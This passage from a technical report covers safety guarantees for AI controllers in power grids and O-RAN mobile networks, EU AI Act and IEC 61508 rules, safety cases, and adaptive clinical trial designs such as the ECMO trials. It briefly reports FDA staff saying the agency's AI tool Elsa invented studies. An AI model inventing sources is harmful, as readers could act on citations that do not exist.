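Discarded packets count as leaving the queue, so the filter could meet this limit by discarding packets from an emergency call. Bilal and colleagues therefore also let the operator set a minimum level of service for protected traffic.

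The proof depends on A and on how fully the equipment carries out instructions. If the equipment delivers at least 80% of the service requested, the filter has to request 12.5 megabytes to be sure that 10 are sent. Bilal and colleagues suggest estimating this percentage from measurements, by taking a value near the bottom of the observed range and subtracting a margin. This is sensible, but it makes part of the guarantee statistical. They tested the filter in simulation and left tests on real schedulers for future work.

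### Energy controllers with service limits

Most published controllers that put cells to sleep learn to stay within service limits during training, without proof that they always will. *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* trains a network with two layers of 64 neurons on seven simulated cells. It uses a growing training penalty, as many grid controllers do, to limit average delay, lost throughput and missed service targets.

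In normal traffic, the learned controller used 41% less energy than leaving every cell on, and missed the service target 0.72% of the time. A simple rule that puts cells to sleep below a fixed load saved 57% and never missed the target. In heavy traffic, both met the target, and the learned controller saved slightly more energy, 10.5% against 9.7%. In a type of heavy traffic absent from training, both again met the target, but the simple rule saved more. The learned controller's clearest advantage was that it switched cells on and off less often.

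The same study shows that a learned limit can become unreliable outside its training conditions. A version trained only on normal traffic missed the target 0.04% of the time in normal traffic but 47% of the time in heavy traffic.

Reiss and colleagues tuned their outage limit on an earlier week's data. This makes the limit calibrated, which is more than a training penalty provides, but it is neither proved nor bounded, because their controller sometimes exceeded it. Current verifiers could easily handle networks this small, but the studies lack a justified limit on how fast traffic can change, like the four percentage points a minute assumed in the base-station example.

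### Several controllers on the same cells

Even a controller with a proven guarantee may share a cell with other controllers. In a traditional radio network, one manufacturer supplies both the equipment and the software that controls it. The Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) design opens the interfaces between them, so an operator can install control applications from different companies. Applications called xApps run on a controller that acts within 10 milliseconds to a second. A slower controller handles decisions that take a second or longer. One application may save energy while another balances load, and both can affect the same cells.

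Suppose cells X and Y cover the same square, and cell Z covers a busy station next door. All three have the same capacity. X is 30% full, Y is 40% full and Z is 95% full. An energy controller can put a cell to sleep, and a capacity controller can move phones off a crowded cell. Each may do so only if the cell that receives the phones stays at or below 80%.

The energy controller calculates that putting X to sleep will raise Y's load to 70%, which is allowed. At the same moment, the capacity controller calculates that moving 35 points of load from Z to Y will raise Y's load to 75%, which is also allowed. When both actions take effect, Y's load reaches 40 + 30 + 35 = 105% of its capacity, and people in the square and at the station lose service.

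A verifier could have proved each controller correct, because each proof would assume that nothing else adds load to Y. Software that checks only whether two applications change the same setting would also miss the problem, since one controller changes a sleep mode and the other assigns phones to cells. Engineers call this an indirect conflict. According to Belter and Głąbowski, O-RAN's existing protections mostly follow fixed rules, and some undo a change only after performance has dropped.

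### Promises between controllers

Assume-guarantee reasoning is one way to prove that controllers are safe together. Each controller has a guarantee about its own actions and assumptions about the other controllers' actions. Engineers prove that each controller meets its guarantee while its assumptions hold, and then that the other controllers' guarantees make those assumptions true.

In the example, Y is 40 points below the 80% limit. The operator could let the energy controller add at most 30 points and the capacity controller at most 10. Y then reaches at most 80% whatever the two do, which leaves the last 20 points for growth in demand from phones already on the cell. Neither company has to reveal its neural network to the other, and if one retrains its controller, only that controller's proof needs redoing. The drawback is wasted capacity, because on a night when the energy controller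 adds nothing, the capacity controller still can't move more than 10 points, even though the station is overcrowded.

The reasoning can easily become circular. If each controller is guaranteed to behave safely only while the other does, both can behave unsafely without violating either guarantee. The usual solution is to argue step by step. Each controller must behave safely at the next step if the other has done so at every step up to now. If both start safely, both remain safe, because neither can be the first to fail.

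Bilal and colleagues use bounds in a similar way. Each filter has a limit on the traffic it may send, which the next filter uses as its limit on arrivals. When traffic flows in only one direction, the bounds can be worked out in order, but in a loop each bound depends on the others. Suppose each of two filters may send out 10 units plus half of what it receives from the other. Their bounds settle at 20 units each, since 10 + ½ × 20 = 20. If each could send out 10 units plus 1.1 times what it receives, the bounds would grow without limit and the proof would fail. Their theorem for loops therefore requires a "small-gain" condition, which ensures that the bounds settle.

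### Rechecking decisions before they take effect

Fixed budgets are wasteful and have to be agreed on in advance. Belter and Głąbowski propose a layer between the controllers and the network that would work out at run time which decisions are compatible. It keeps protection separate from the AI, an idea borrowed from the Simplex architecture.

Their formal model describes each controller by its goal, the network state it observes, its possible actions, the resources and other controllers it depends on, and its priority. A decision d has three parts: an action a, a set of assumptions α, and a set of dependencies δ (unrelated to risk here). The decision is valid at time t only if the network's state at t satisfies α and the dependencies are still close to δ.

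For the energy controller in the example, the action a is to put X to sleep, α includes the condition that Y is at or below 50%, and δ includes Y's spare capacity. If the capacity controller acts first, Y rises to 75%. The condition is then false, so the layer stops the energy controller from putting X to sleep.

The layer can accept an action, modify it, delay it, reject it or undo it later. In Belter and Głąbowski's example, an energy controller tries to switch off a frequency band just as another controller predicts more traffic. The layer reduces the band's power instead, to keep it available. Priorities determine which controller yields, and keeping a service running would normally outrank saving energy.

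The order of events matters more than it appears to in the model. If the layer checks both decisions while Y is still at 40%, both are valid and the overload happens anyway. To prevent this, the layer would have to check decisions one at a time, or reserve capacity as soon as it approves an action. Checking pairs of decisions for conflicts isn't enough either. If three controllers each want to add 15 points to Y, any two fit within the 40 points to spare, but all three need 45.

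Because a neural network doesn't come with a list of its assumptions, Belter and Głąbowski would compile one from the operator's fixed limits, a record of conditions at the time of the decision, tools that estimate which inputs mattered, and the results of similar past decisions. They accept that the list may be incomplete. In doubtful cases, the layer would treat a decision as valid only while conditions stay as they were when it was made. Conditions on a busy network change constantly, so this rule could block most decisions unless somebody defines how much change is harmless.

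Deciding, checking and acting must also fit within one control cycle, which for an xApp may be as short as 10 milliseconds. If the layer can't resolve a conflict in time, it rejects the lower-priority action and lets the other go ahead. This is a reasonable way to choose between them, but it doesn't establish that the remaining action is safe.

Belter and Głąbowski have not yet built or tested the layer. They don't know how much delay it would add or how well it would work with many controllers, and they leave open how to rank goals that have no common measure. Their model describes the problem clearly, but it doesn't yet include a theorem that a network using the layer stays within its limits.

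### What a digital twin can certify

Many operators hope to settle such questions by trying each action on a digital twin first. Belter and Głąbowski point out that a twin predicts an action's likely effects but does not establish that the action should be allowed.

A twin is good at finding problems. If an accurate twin shows that an action would overload Y, that is a strong reason to stop it. A good result, like any test record, covers only the kinds of conditions tested, so it provides no evidence about the action's effects during a sudden crowd if the twin never simulated one.

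As with predicted voltages on a grid, a twin can support a stronger guarantee if somebody can bound its errors and the operator leaves a margin of that size. The bound must also include errors caused by old data. If load can rise by four points a minute, a twin that receives measurements every 15 minutes may be off by 60 points before the next update. An operator could still use such a twin to help plan tomorrow's sleep schedule, but not to certify that a cell is safe to switch off now.

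The twin also has to include the other controllers. If the energy controller tests only its own action, an otherwise perfect twin will predict that Y rises to 70%, and the capacity controller's separate test will predict 75%. The overload appears only when both actions run in the same simulation.

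## Law and standards for AI in energy and telecommunications

Grid and telecommunications regulators currently ask for evidence such as a record of how the developer handled risks, test results, failure rates for protective equipment and logs of every change. They don't require operators to prove mathematically that a learned controller is safe. A proof can support some of this evidence, but how much it helps depends on which rules apply.

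### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in supplying electricity or running critical digital infrastructure, such as public mobile networks. The Act applies to any supplier that sells in the EU, including British ones.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 and clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the amendment's explanatory notes, a system meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function.

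The purpose of a program that puts mobile cells to sleep to save energy therefore doesn't make it high-risk. The effects of its failure might, since it could switch off a village's only cell and cause an emergency call to fail. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* put network optimisation and load prediction outside the high-risk category, so most of these programs would probably fall outside it too.

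The European Commission's examples for electricity are hard to tell apart. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it flags them for an operator to check. An AI that warns the control room of a coming outage is not high-risk either, because the Commission reasons that the warning is only one precaution among several and that a false warning causes no outage. This overlooks missed warnings, which matter once operators rely on the system. The Commission also leaves out forecasts of grid imbalance, although it accepts that a faulty forecast can affect the grid's stability.

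One of the Act's original explanatory notes describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Fire alarms and run-time monitors fit this description. A controller that dispatches power stations fits it badly, because a grid can't run without dispatch. Suppose an operator builds a Simplex system with an AI optimiser and a monitor made of ordinary code. The optimiser might fall outside the high-risk category because it only optimises, and the monitor might fall outside it because it isn't AI. The Act would then not require anyone to show that the monitor works.

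The draft guidelines add a further condition, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The system is high-risk only if a government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A national grid operator is an obvious candidate for designation, but a company that manages a few hundred thousand car chargers may not be, even though that many chargers could together disturb the grid.

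These guidelines are not binding, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in mid-November.

### What the Act demands

Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep logs and write technical documentation. Four of the Act's requirements matter most for a safety guarantee:

- **Risk management.** The provider must reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.
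- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an "appropriate" level, which the provider states in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness.** The system must cope with errors and faults, and the Act names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.
- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely.

The thresholds are the closest the Act comes to requiring a quantitative guarantee. A provider could set one at a 0.1% chance per year of breaking a voltage limit and offer a verified bound as evidence. But the Act doesn't set the figure or give a proof more weight than a good test record, so a provider could instead choose a threshold that ordinary tests can check, such as an average forecast error below 3%.

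CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the two European standards bodies responsible for AI, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level either. The provider therefore chooses the risk limit δ, at least at first. For AI in critical infrastructure, the provider also does its own conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, with no outside body involved. A regulator might not see the evidence unless it asks for it or something goes wrong.

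Human oversight of a grid controller needs careful design. A grid has no safe off state, so the stop button has to hand control to a backup rather than just switch the controller off. An operator also can't review every action of a fast controller. Even without autonomous AI, balancing instructions from NESO's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026).

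### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. These dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension if the technical standards are late.

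The standards matter because a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). To save time, they decided to skip the final vote on a standard if national members supported the draft, and to deal with any remaining comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

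The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning how the provider organises and documents its work. The standards on risk management, on logging, and on accuracy and robustness are still drafts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the one on accuracy and robustness with a date of January 2027. A company building a grid controller today can therefore show that it runs its projects properly, but no harmonised standard specifies how accurate or robust the controller has to be.

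One document, ISO/IEC 24029-2, provides a method for choosing and applying formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* lists an identical European version as in development. The method would suit the output bounds described earlier, such as a proof that small measurement errors can't change a battery's charging rate by more than a set amount. Such a proof wouldn't show that a whole grid remains stable.

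### Integrity levels

Engineers had ways to set numerical safety targets for control equipment long before the AI Act. The main international standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a valve that must close when the pressure gets too high. It is voluntary, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats it as good practice. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs):

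| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time it has to act | Dangerous failures in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

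The chance of failure per demand applies to functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. For continuous use, the highest failure rate that SIL 4 allows would take about 34,000 years to demonstrate by testing one system.

Engineers calculate whether hardware meets these figures from the failure rates of its parts. For software, the standard mostly prescribes design and checking methods, which become stricter at higher levels. Its 2010 edition recommends formal proof for verifying software at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. The standard therefore accepts proof as a way to rule out programming errors, but a proof can't make up for an unreliable sensor or processor, and engineers can't simply treat it as a failure probability of zero in the hardware calculation.

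The same edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. A deeper problem is that the standard calls for developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network.

A technical report from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, offers a way to think about this. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

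- Class I: existing functional safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards fall short, but additional methods could make up the difference.
- Class III: nobody has yet identified methods that would be enough.

The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that can affect such a function only indirectly. It contains no binding requirements. A planned three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the report's ideas into requirements, guidance and worked examples.

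Under this scheme, it would be very hard to justify using a large neural network as a grid's last line of defence. It is much easier to keep the neural network outside the safety function and have a simple monitor and backup controller meet the required integrity level, since engineers can develop and prove these by established methods.

The AI still affects safety because it determines how often the backup has to act. Suppose the backup fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the AI needs the backup once every two years, the system fails about once in 2,000 years. If a new version of the AI needs the same backup 50 times a year, the system fails about once in 20 years.

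### A safety case for a grid controller

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Neither an integrity level nor a proof shows by itself that a controller is safe enough for a particular control room. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence at the bottom.

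Suppose an AI controller sets the output of batteries and generators on a regional grid every 15 minutes. An exact filter corrects its actions, and a monitor hands control to a backup if the grid stops matching the model. The main claim is that the controller will cause a breach of the voltage or line limits no more than once in 100 years on average. The argument divides the possible causes into four, using invented rates:

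| Supporting claim | Evidence | Estimated breaches |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, no action that passes the filter breaks a limit | Machine-checked proof | None |
| The model is accurate enough, or the backup takes over in time | Predictions compared with measurements; records of real disturbances; tests of the monitor and backup | One in 1,000 years |
| The control room runs the software that engineers verified | Signed software and a record of every change | One in 2,000 years |
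| The measurements are accurate enough | Calibration, and cross-checks between meters | One in 2,000 years |

The second estimate assumes that the model's error exceeds the safety margin once in ten years, and that the monitor and backup fail to deal with it one time in 100. Adding the four rates gives 0.002 breaches a year, or one in 500 years, so the controller meets its target. The sum is valid even if the causes are related, because any overlap makes the true total smaller.

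Suppose developers connect several solar farms to the region and nobody updates the model, so that the model's error exceeds the margin once a year instead. The total rises to 0.011 breaches a year, or one every 91 years. The controller now misses its target, even though the proof is still correct. Model validation and change control therefore deserve at least as much attention from the regulator as the proof.

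The estimated rates are also the easiest part of the argument to get wrong. No control room has 2,000 years of records, so engineers would have to combine failure data from many sites with judgment. The regulator should ask how much the total changes if a rate is ten times too low. For example, if the chance of running the wrong software were ten times higher, the total would be 0.0065 a year, which still meets the target but by a much smaller margin.

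A safety case can also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. They criticise much recent work on safety cases for general-purpose AI because it bases the case for release on tests of the finished system finding no problem. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. A grid operator should likewise start the safety case before training the controller, while it can still change the filter, the sensors or the amount of reserve, and keep the case up to date until it retires the system.

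The evidence in a safety case also has to support the claim it is cited for. Before the 2019 blackout, Britain's grid operator relied on the Hornsea wind farm's own certification. A safety case could have cited that certification and still been wrong. A better one would have required an independent test of the turbine controllers or a margin in case they failed.

British law requires gas network operators to prepare a safety case and have the Health and Safety Executive accept it, but places no equivalent duty on electricity network operators.

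### What electricity regulators ask for

Most electricity rules apply to the result, whatever software produced it. NESO has to keep the British grid within the limits of the Security and Quality of Supply Standard whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network chooses the dispatch. An operator that breaks the standard can't use a valid safety proof as an excuse if the model behind the proof was wrong.

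Ofgem's 2025 guidance on AI describes good practice for energy companies and adds no new legal duties. Ofgem wants AI to be safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and asks companies to match their governance to the risk. The UK government says Ofgem is also developing an AI Regulatory Laboratory and a technical sandbox, where companies could discuss or test AI systems.

The government doubts that the present rules are enough. In its September 2026 paper, it notes that many regulatory frameworks are based on the assumption that systems are static and deterministic. It asks the industry how to assure a whole energy system in which many AI components interact, instead of each application separately. It considers staged deployment important, with "shadow operation" (the AI makes decisions but doesn't carry them out) and a gradual transfer of responsibility. The consultation closed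 on 6 November, and a national strategy on AI for clean energy is to follow.

Ofgem approved the lower minimum for inertia only after NESO had quantified the remaining risk. That evidence concerned the grid's reserves rather than an AI controller, but the case suggests how a guarantee for AI could pay for itself, by justifying a smaller safety margin to a regulator that can check the calculation.

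In North America, the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. They contain no separate approval process for AI, but several would apply to a learned controller:

- Transmission operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes.
- Control-room operators must hold a NERC certificate, which software can't obtain.
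- Planners must compare their grid models with the real system's behaviour at least every two years.
- Companies must record and control software changes on the most important systems.

Comparing models with real behaviour provides useful evidence for the second claim in the safety case, although two years is a long interval between comparisons for a controller that engineers retrain every month. NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which discusses benefits and risks for operators but isn't an enforceable standard.

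Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, the UK and several other countries issued joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They recommend keeping people responsible for safety decisions, testing AI before it is used on live equipment and making sure the plant can fall back to a safe state without the AI. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and sets no limits on failure rates, but it fits a Simplex design well.

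CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe's energy transition* describes AI-EFFECT, an EU project that is building a facility to collect test evidence. The facility links laboratories in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal, and the project plans procedures for risk assessment and certification. The German site will compare AI with conventional engineering methods for managing congestion on local grids. Such comparisons could help to validate a world model.

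### What telecommunications regulators ask for

If the Commission keeps its draft examples, the AI Act will impose few requirements on most controllers that save energy or balance load on a mobile network, and older duties to keep the network working will matter more.

In the UK, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures against "security compromises". The term includes anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network, not only hacking, so a faulty AI controller that puts the wrong cells to sleep could count. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a provider up to 10% of its turnover for breaking its security duties. Ofcom's resilience guidance also advises providers to avoid single points of failure, and a controller that can switch off every cell in a city is one.

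Separate conditions require British providers to take "all necessary measures" to maintain uninterrupted access to emergency services. EU law imposes a similar duty. Neither sets an acceptable probability of a failed call, so an operator that wants a verifier to check whether it meets the duty has to choose the number itself, and may later have to defend it.

On 25 June 2023, a configuration error disrupted BT's emergency-call service for over ten hours, and nearly 14,000 calls failed. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, fined BT £17.5 million the following year, judging its preparation as well as the original error. BT lacked adequate warning systems or procedures for assessing the problem, and poor instructions made it hard for staff to switch to the backup platform. A provider with a proven controller and an untested backup could expect the same criticism.

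An operator could help show that it took the necessary measures by keeping evidence that it checked each change. For example, it could keep a certificate that every decision to put a cell to sleep left all callers with a working route, along with results from regular test calls. Under telecommunications rules, such evidence does not guarantee a lighter penalty, and after a serious failure the regulator would want to know why the certificate had been wrong.

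### When the operator retrains the controller

Approval normally applies to a particular version of a system, but operators may want to retrain a controller every month as demand changes. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", with an exception for a system that keeps learning in use if the provider described the changes and assessed their effects in advance. Under this exception, a provider could keep the filter, the permitted actions and the tests that each new version must pass the same, while letting the neural network's weights change.

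If an operator starts using a high-risk controller before 2 December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Union did not specify in the Omnibus whether new model weights count as a significant design change, so an operator might put off a useful safety improvement to avoid triggering the full set of duties.

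IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse the effect of any change to a safety function and repeat whatever checks the change affects. This favours filters and backup controllers, because their proofs still hold after the AI is retrained. Engineers then mainly have to check that the new version doesn't trigger the backup too often.

Even that check can take months. Suppose the safety case allows the AI ten rescues a year. By the rule of three, a new version would have to run in shadow operation for about 110 days without a rescue to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. An operator that retrains every month would replace the version before then. It could retrain less often, or shorten the wait by testing in a simulator if the safety case includes evidence that the simulator is accurate enough.

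## What a clinical trial must protect when AI helps to design or run it

Engineers can model a grid or a mobile network in advance, but the people who run a clinical trial don't yet know what the treatment does. A safety specification for AI in trials therefore has to protect participants from effects that nobody has measured. It also has to protect the trial's result, because doctors may rely on it for decades.

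### How a trial works

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug prevents strokes. Its staff write a protocol, which sets out in advance whom they will recruit, what treatment each person will get, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Its eligibility criteria state who may join, such as people over 50 who have had one stroke and have healthy kidneys. Randomisation, in the simplest case a coin toss, decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo (an inactive copy). Otherwise, doctors might give the drug to healthier patients and make it look better than it is. Blinding keeps participants and doctors from knowing who got which, so their hopes can't affect what they report.

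The endpoint is the outcome that decides the result, such as a stroke within two years. In an interim analysis, statisticians examine the results while the trial is still running. They show these results to an independent data monitoring committee, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who can advise the company to stop the trial if the drug is hurting people or has clearly worked.

### What an AI's error can harm

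AI can help at almost every stage, and the people it puts at risk differ from one use to the next.

| Use of AI | Example of an error | Who or what it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the protocol | An endpoint that is easy to measure but matters little to patients | Future patients |
| Selecting patients and sites | Software overlooks people with incomplete medical records | The people left out, and later patients like them |
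| Choosing doses | A starting dose that is too high | Participants |
| Changing allocation | More people get a treatment that looked better by luck | Participants and the result |
| Predicting outcomes | A company abandons a drug that works | Future patients |
| Flagging adverse events (medical problems during the trial) | Software misses a pattern of liver damage | Participants |

A committee can reject a bad draft before anyone enrols, but a missed adverse event is harder to catch because there is no alert for anyone to review.

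The best-documented recent use of AI in trials is for reporting data. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) announced two cancer trials designed to send it results and safety signals as they arise. In AstraZeneca's lymphoma trial, Paradigm Health's AI-powered platform takes data directly from patients' electronic records, according to HealthDay's *FDA Moves to Real-Time Clinical Trial Patient Monitoring, Faster Drug Review* (2026). The FDA had already received and validated signals from that trial, while Amgen was still choosing hospitals for the other, a lung cancer trial. This shows that data can reach the regulator quickly. The announcement doesn't include a case in which the system caught a harm earlier, or a figure for how many harms it misses.

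The FDA also proposed a pilot programme to test whether AI can improve safety monitoring, dose selection and decisions about whether to continue developing a drug (Akin, *FDA Makes Moves To Modernize Drug Development, Clinical Trial Paradigm*, 2026). Companies and academics asked the FDA for clearer aims and specific metrics (RAPS, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*).

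Algorithms that change each treatment's share of participants during a trial have been in use for longer. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists the cancer trials BATTLE and I-SPY 2, and the pneumonia trial REMAP-CAP, which its organisers later adapted for COVID-19. The algorithms in these trials belong to the same family as Thompson sampling, a popular machine-learning method that gives each treatment a share of participants equal to the current probability that it is the best one. Statisticians write these formulas down and can simulate them before the trial starts, which they can't do with a general-purpose model's judgment.

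Most of the evidence on AI for drafting and prediction comes from companies. Lindus Health, which ran one of the ARIA pilots, described software that predicts trial outcomes from past data and generates protocols, but gave no error rates. Several FDA employees told CNN that the agency's own AI tool, Elsa, regularly invented studies, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. Someone could be hurt if an invented study were used to justify a starting dose.

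### Three duties that conflict

The people who run a trial must keep the risk to participants reasonable for what they may learn from the trial, explain the trial honestly before participants consent, and select participants fairly. Fair selection means that they must not concentrate the risk on people who find it hard to refuse, and must not leave out groups who will later take the drug.

A trial must also produce a valid result. The Type I error rate, the probability that a trial declares an ineffective treatment effective, typically has to stay below 2.5% or 5%. The estimate of the treatment's effect should not be systematically too high or too low. The protocol also has to specify which effect the trial will measure. If a third of participants stop taking the drug, for example, the effect of prescribing it differs from the effect of taking it.

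Future patients need the trial's results soon, and they need the trial to have enough power, meaning a high probability of detecting a treatment that works. A new drug now takes 10 to 12 years to reach the market.

These duties can conflict even in a simple trial. Suppose a trial enrols 100 critically ill newborns, and the survival rate is 60% with the usual treatment and 90% with a new one. The table shows how the outcome depends on the share who get the new treatment. The last column gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated difference between the treatments.

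| Share on the new treatment | Expected deaths in the trial | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 28.6 | 7.9 percentage points |
| 50% | 25.0 | 8.1 |
| 55% | 23.5 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 13.0 | 15.8 |

The most precise split gives most newborns the worse treatment. If p₀ and p₁ are the survival rates on the usual and new treatments, the share on the new treatment that gives the greatest power is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ÷ [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))]

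Here that is 0.30 ÷ (0.49 + 0.30), or 38%. Robertson and colleagues point out that this formula assigns more patients to the worse treatment whenever the two success rates add up to more than 100%. They also describe a rule that minimises failures for a given power. It would assign 55% of the newborns to the new treatment, saving one or two lives with almost no loss of precision. Assigning 90% would save many more, but the trial would then need about 380 newborns to match the precision of an equal split, and other hospitals would wait much longer for the answer.

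*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* notes that equal randomisation is sensible while nobody knows which treatment is better, but becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates during a trial. Akin warns that speeding up trials by closing the gaps between phases may mean monitoring patients for longer, because those gaps give side effects time to appear.

The limits on participants' risk and on the Type I error rate should be hard requirements, so that an AI can't trade a participant's safety for a faster result. Emergency calls on a mobile network should be protected in the same way.

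### An effect that the world model cannot contain

The world model for a trial would have to include the treatment's effect, which the trial is run to measure. Until the trial is done, the effect in the model is a guess, and any proof based on the model holds only if that guess is right.

The alternative is a guarantee that holds for every plausible effect, which works well for the validity of the result. Statisticians can design a trial that keeps the Type I error rate below 2.5% whatever the survival rate on the usual treatment. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* describes a similar aim for allocation, in which the share of patients on each treatment converges to a chosen target whatever the unknown success rates are.

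Convergence is guaranteed only in the long run, though, and trials are often small. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials with 200 participants and two treatments, whose success rates were 25% and 35%. In about 14% of trials, Thompson sampling assigned over 20 more people to the worse treatment than to the better one. This happened in about 7% of trials with simple coin tosses, and in 1% or fewer with several other adaptive rules. A guarantee therefore has to specify the algorithm and the size of the trial.

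Protecting participants is harder, because a new drug could plausibly cause serious harm at almost any useful dose. If a dose had to be harmless under every plausible effect, almost no useful dose would pass. A trial's design can limit how many people are exposed before the team notices the harm. Somebody also has to decide which effects are plausible, and in two well-known trials that judgment was wrong.

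### The newborn ECMO trial, 1985

In extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body while the lungs rest. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, tested ECMO on newborns they believed had at least an 80% chance of dying with the usual treatment. They were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the babies, so they used an adaptive rule called randomised play-the-winner.

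The rule worked like drawing balls from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, the statisticians drew a ball to assign the treatment, then put it back. Once the outcome was known, they added an ECMO ball if the baby had survived on ECMO or died on the usual treatment, and a ball for the usual treatment otherwise. The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got the usual treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one other, so the third baby had a 75% chance of ECMO. That baby and all the later babies in the draw got ECMO. After ten babies, a stopping rule ended randomisation, and two more received ECMO directly. All 11 babies on ECMO survived to leave hospital.

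The urn could easily produce a result this lopsided. If ECMO always succeeds and the usual treatment always fails, at most one of the first ten babies gets the usual treatment in 36% of trials, and none do in 9%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the 36% falls to 13%.

The rule protected participants as intended, but the validity of the result depended on a guess about survival rates. The team had calculated that its stopping rule was almost certain to select the better treatment if 90% of patients survived with ECMO and 10% without it. If the treatments had been equally good, the stopping rule would still have selected ECMO half the time, because it treated both alike and always picked one.

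A second trial, at Harvard, soon cast doubt on the guess about the usual treatment. It enrolled newborns with a predicted mortality of 85%, based on past records, according to slides from NIH, the US government's medical research agency. But *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reported that six of the ten who got the usual treatment survived, as did all nine on ECMO. If the prediction had been right, six or more of ten newborns would have survived in only about one trial in 700. Bartlett and colleagues had seen a similar problem when a risk score from earlier years stopped working because treatment had changed. An AI trained on old records could make the same mistake.

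The Harvard trial is also an example of a guarantee that holds for every plausible effect. Its doctors randomised babies equally between two treatments until four had died on one, then gave all later babies the other. The randomised phase could have at most seven deaths, four on one treatment and three on the other, whatever the true survival rates, as long as doctors learned each baby's outcome before the next one joined.

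Across four trials, 77% of newborns survived with ECMO and 44% without it, according to a pooled analysis described in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*. But 11 years after the first trial, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) still called ECMO's value controversial. A more convincing first trial might have saved some of the babies who got the usual treatment in later trials. Robertson and colleagues add that the controversy largely deterred researchers from using adaptive allocation for about 20 years.

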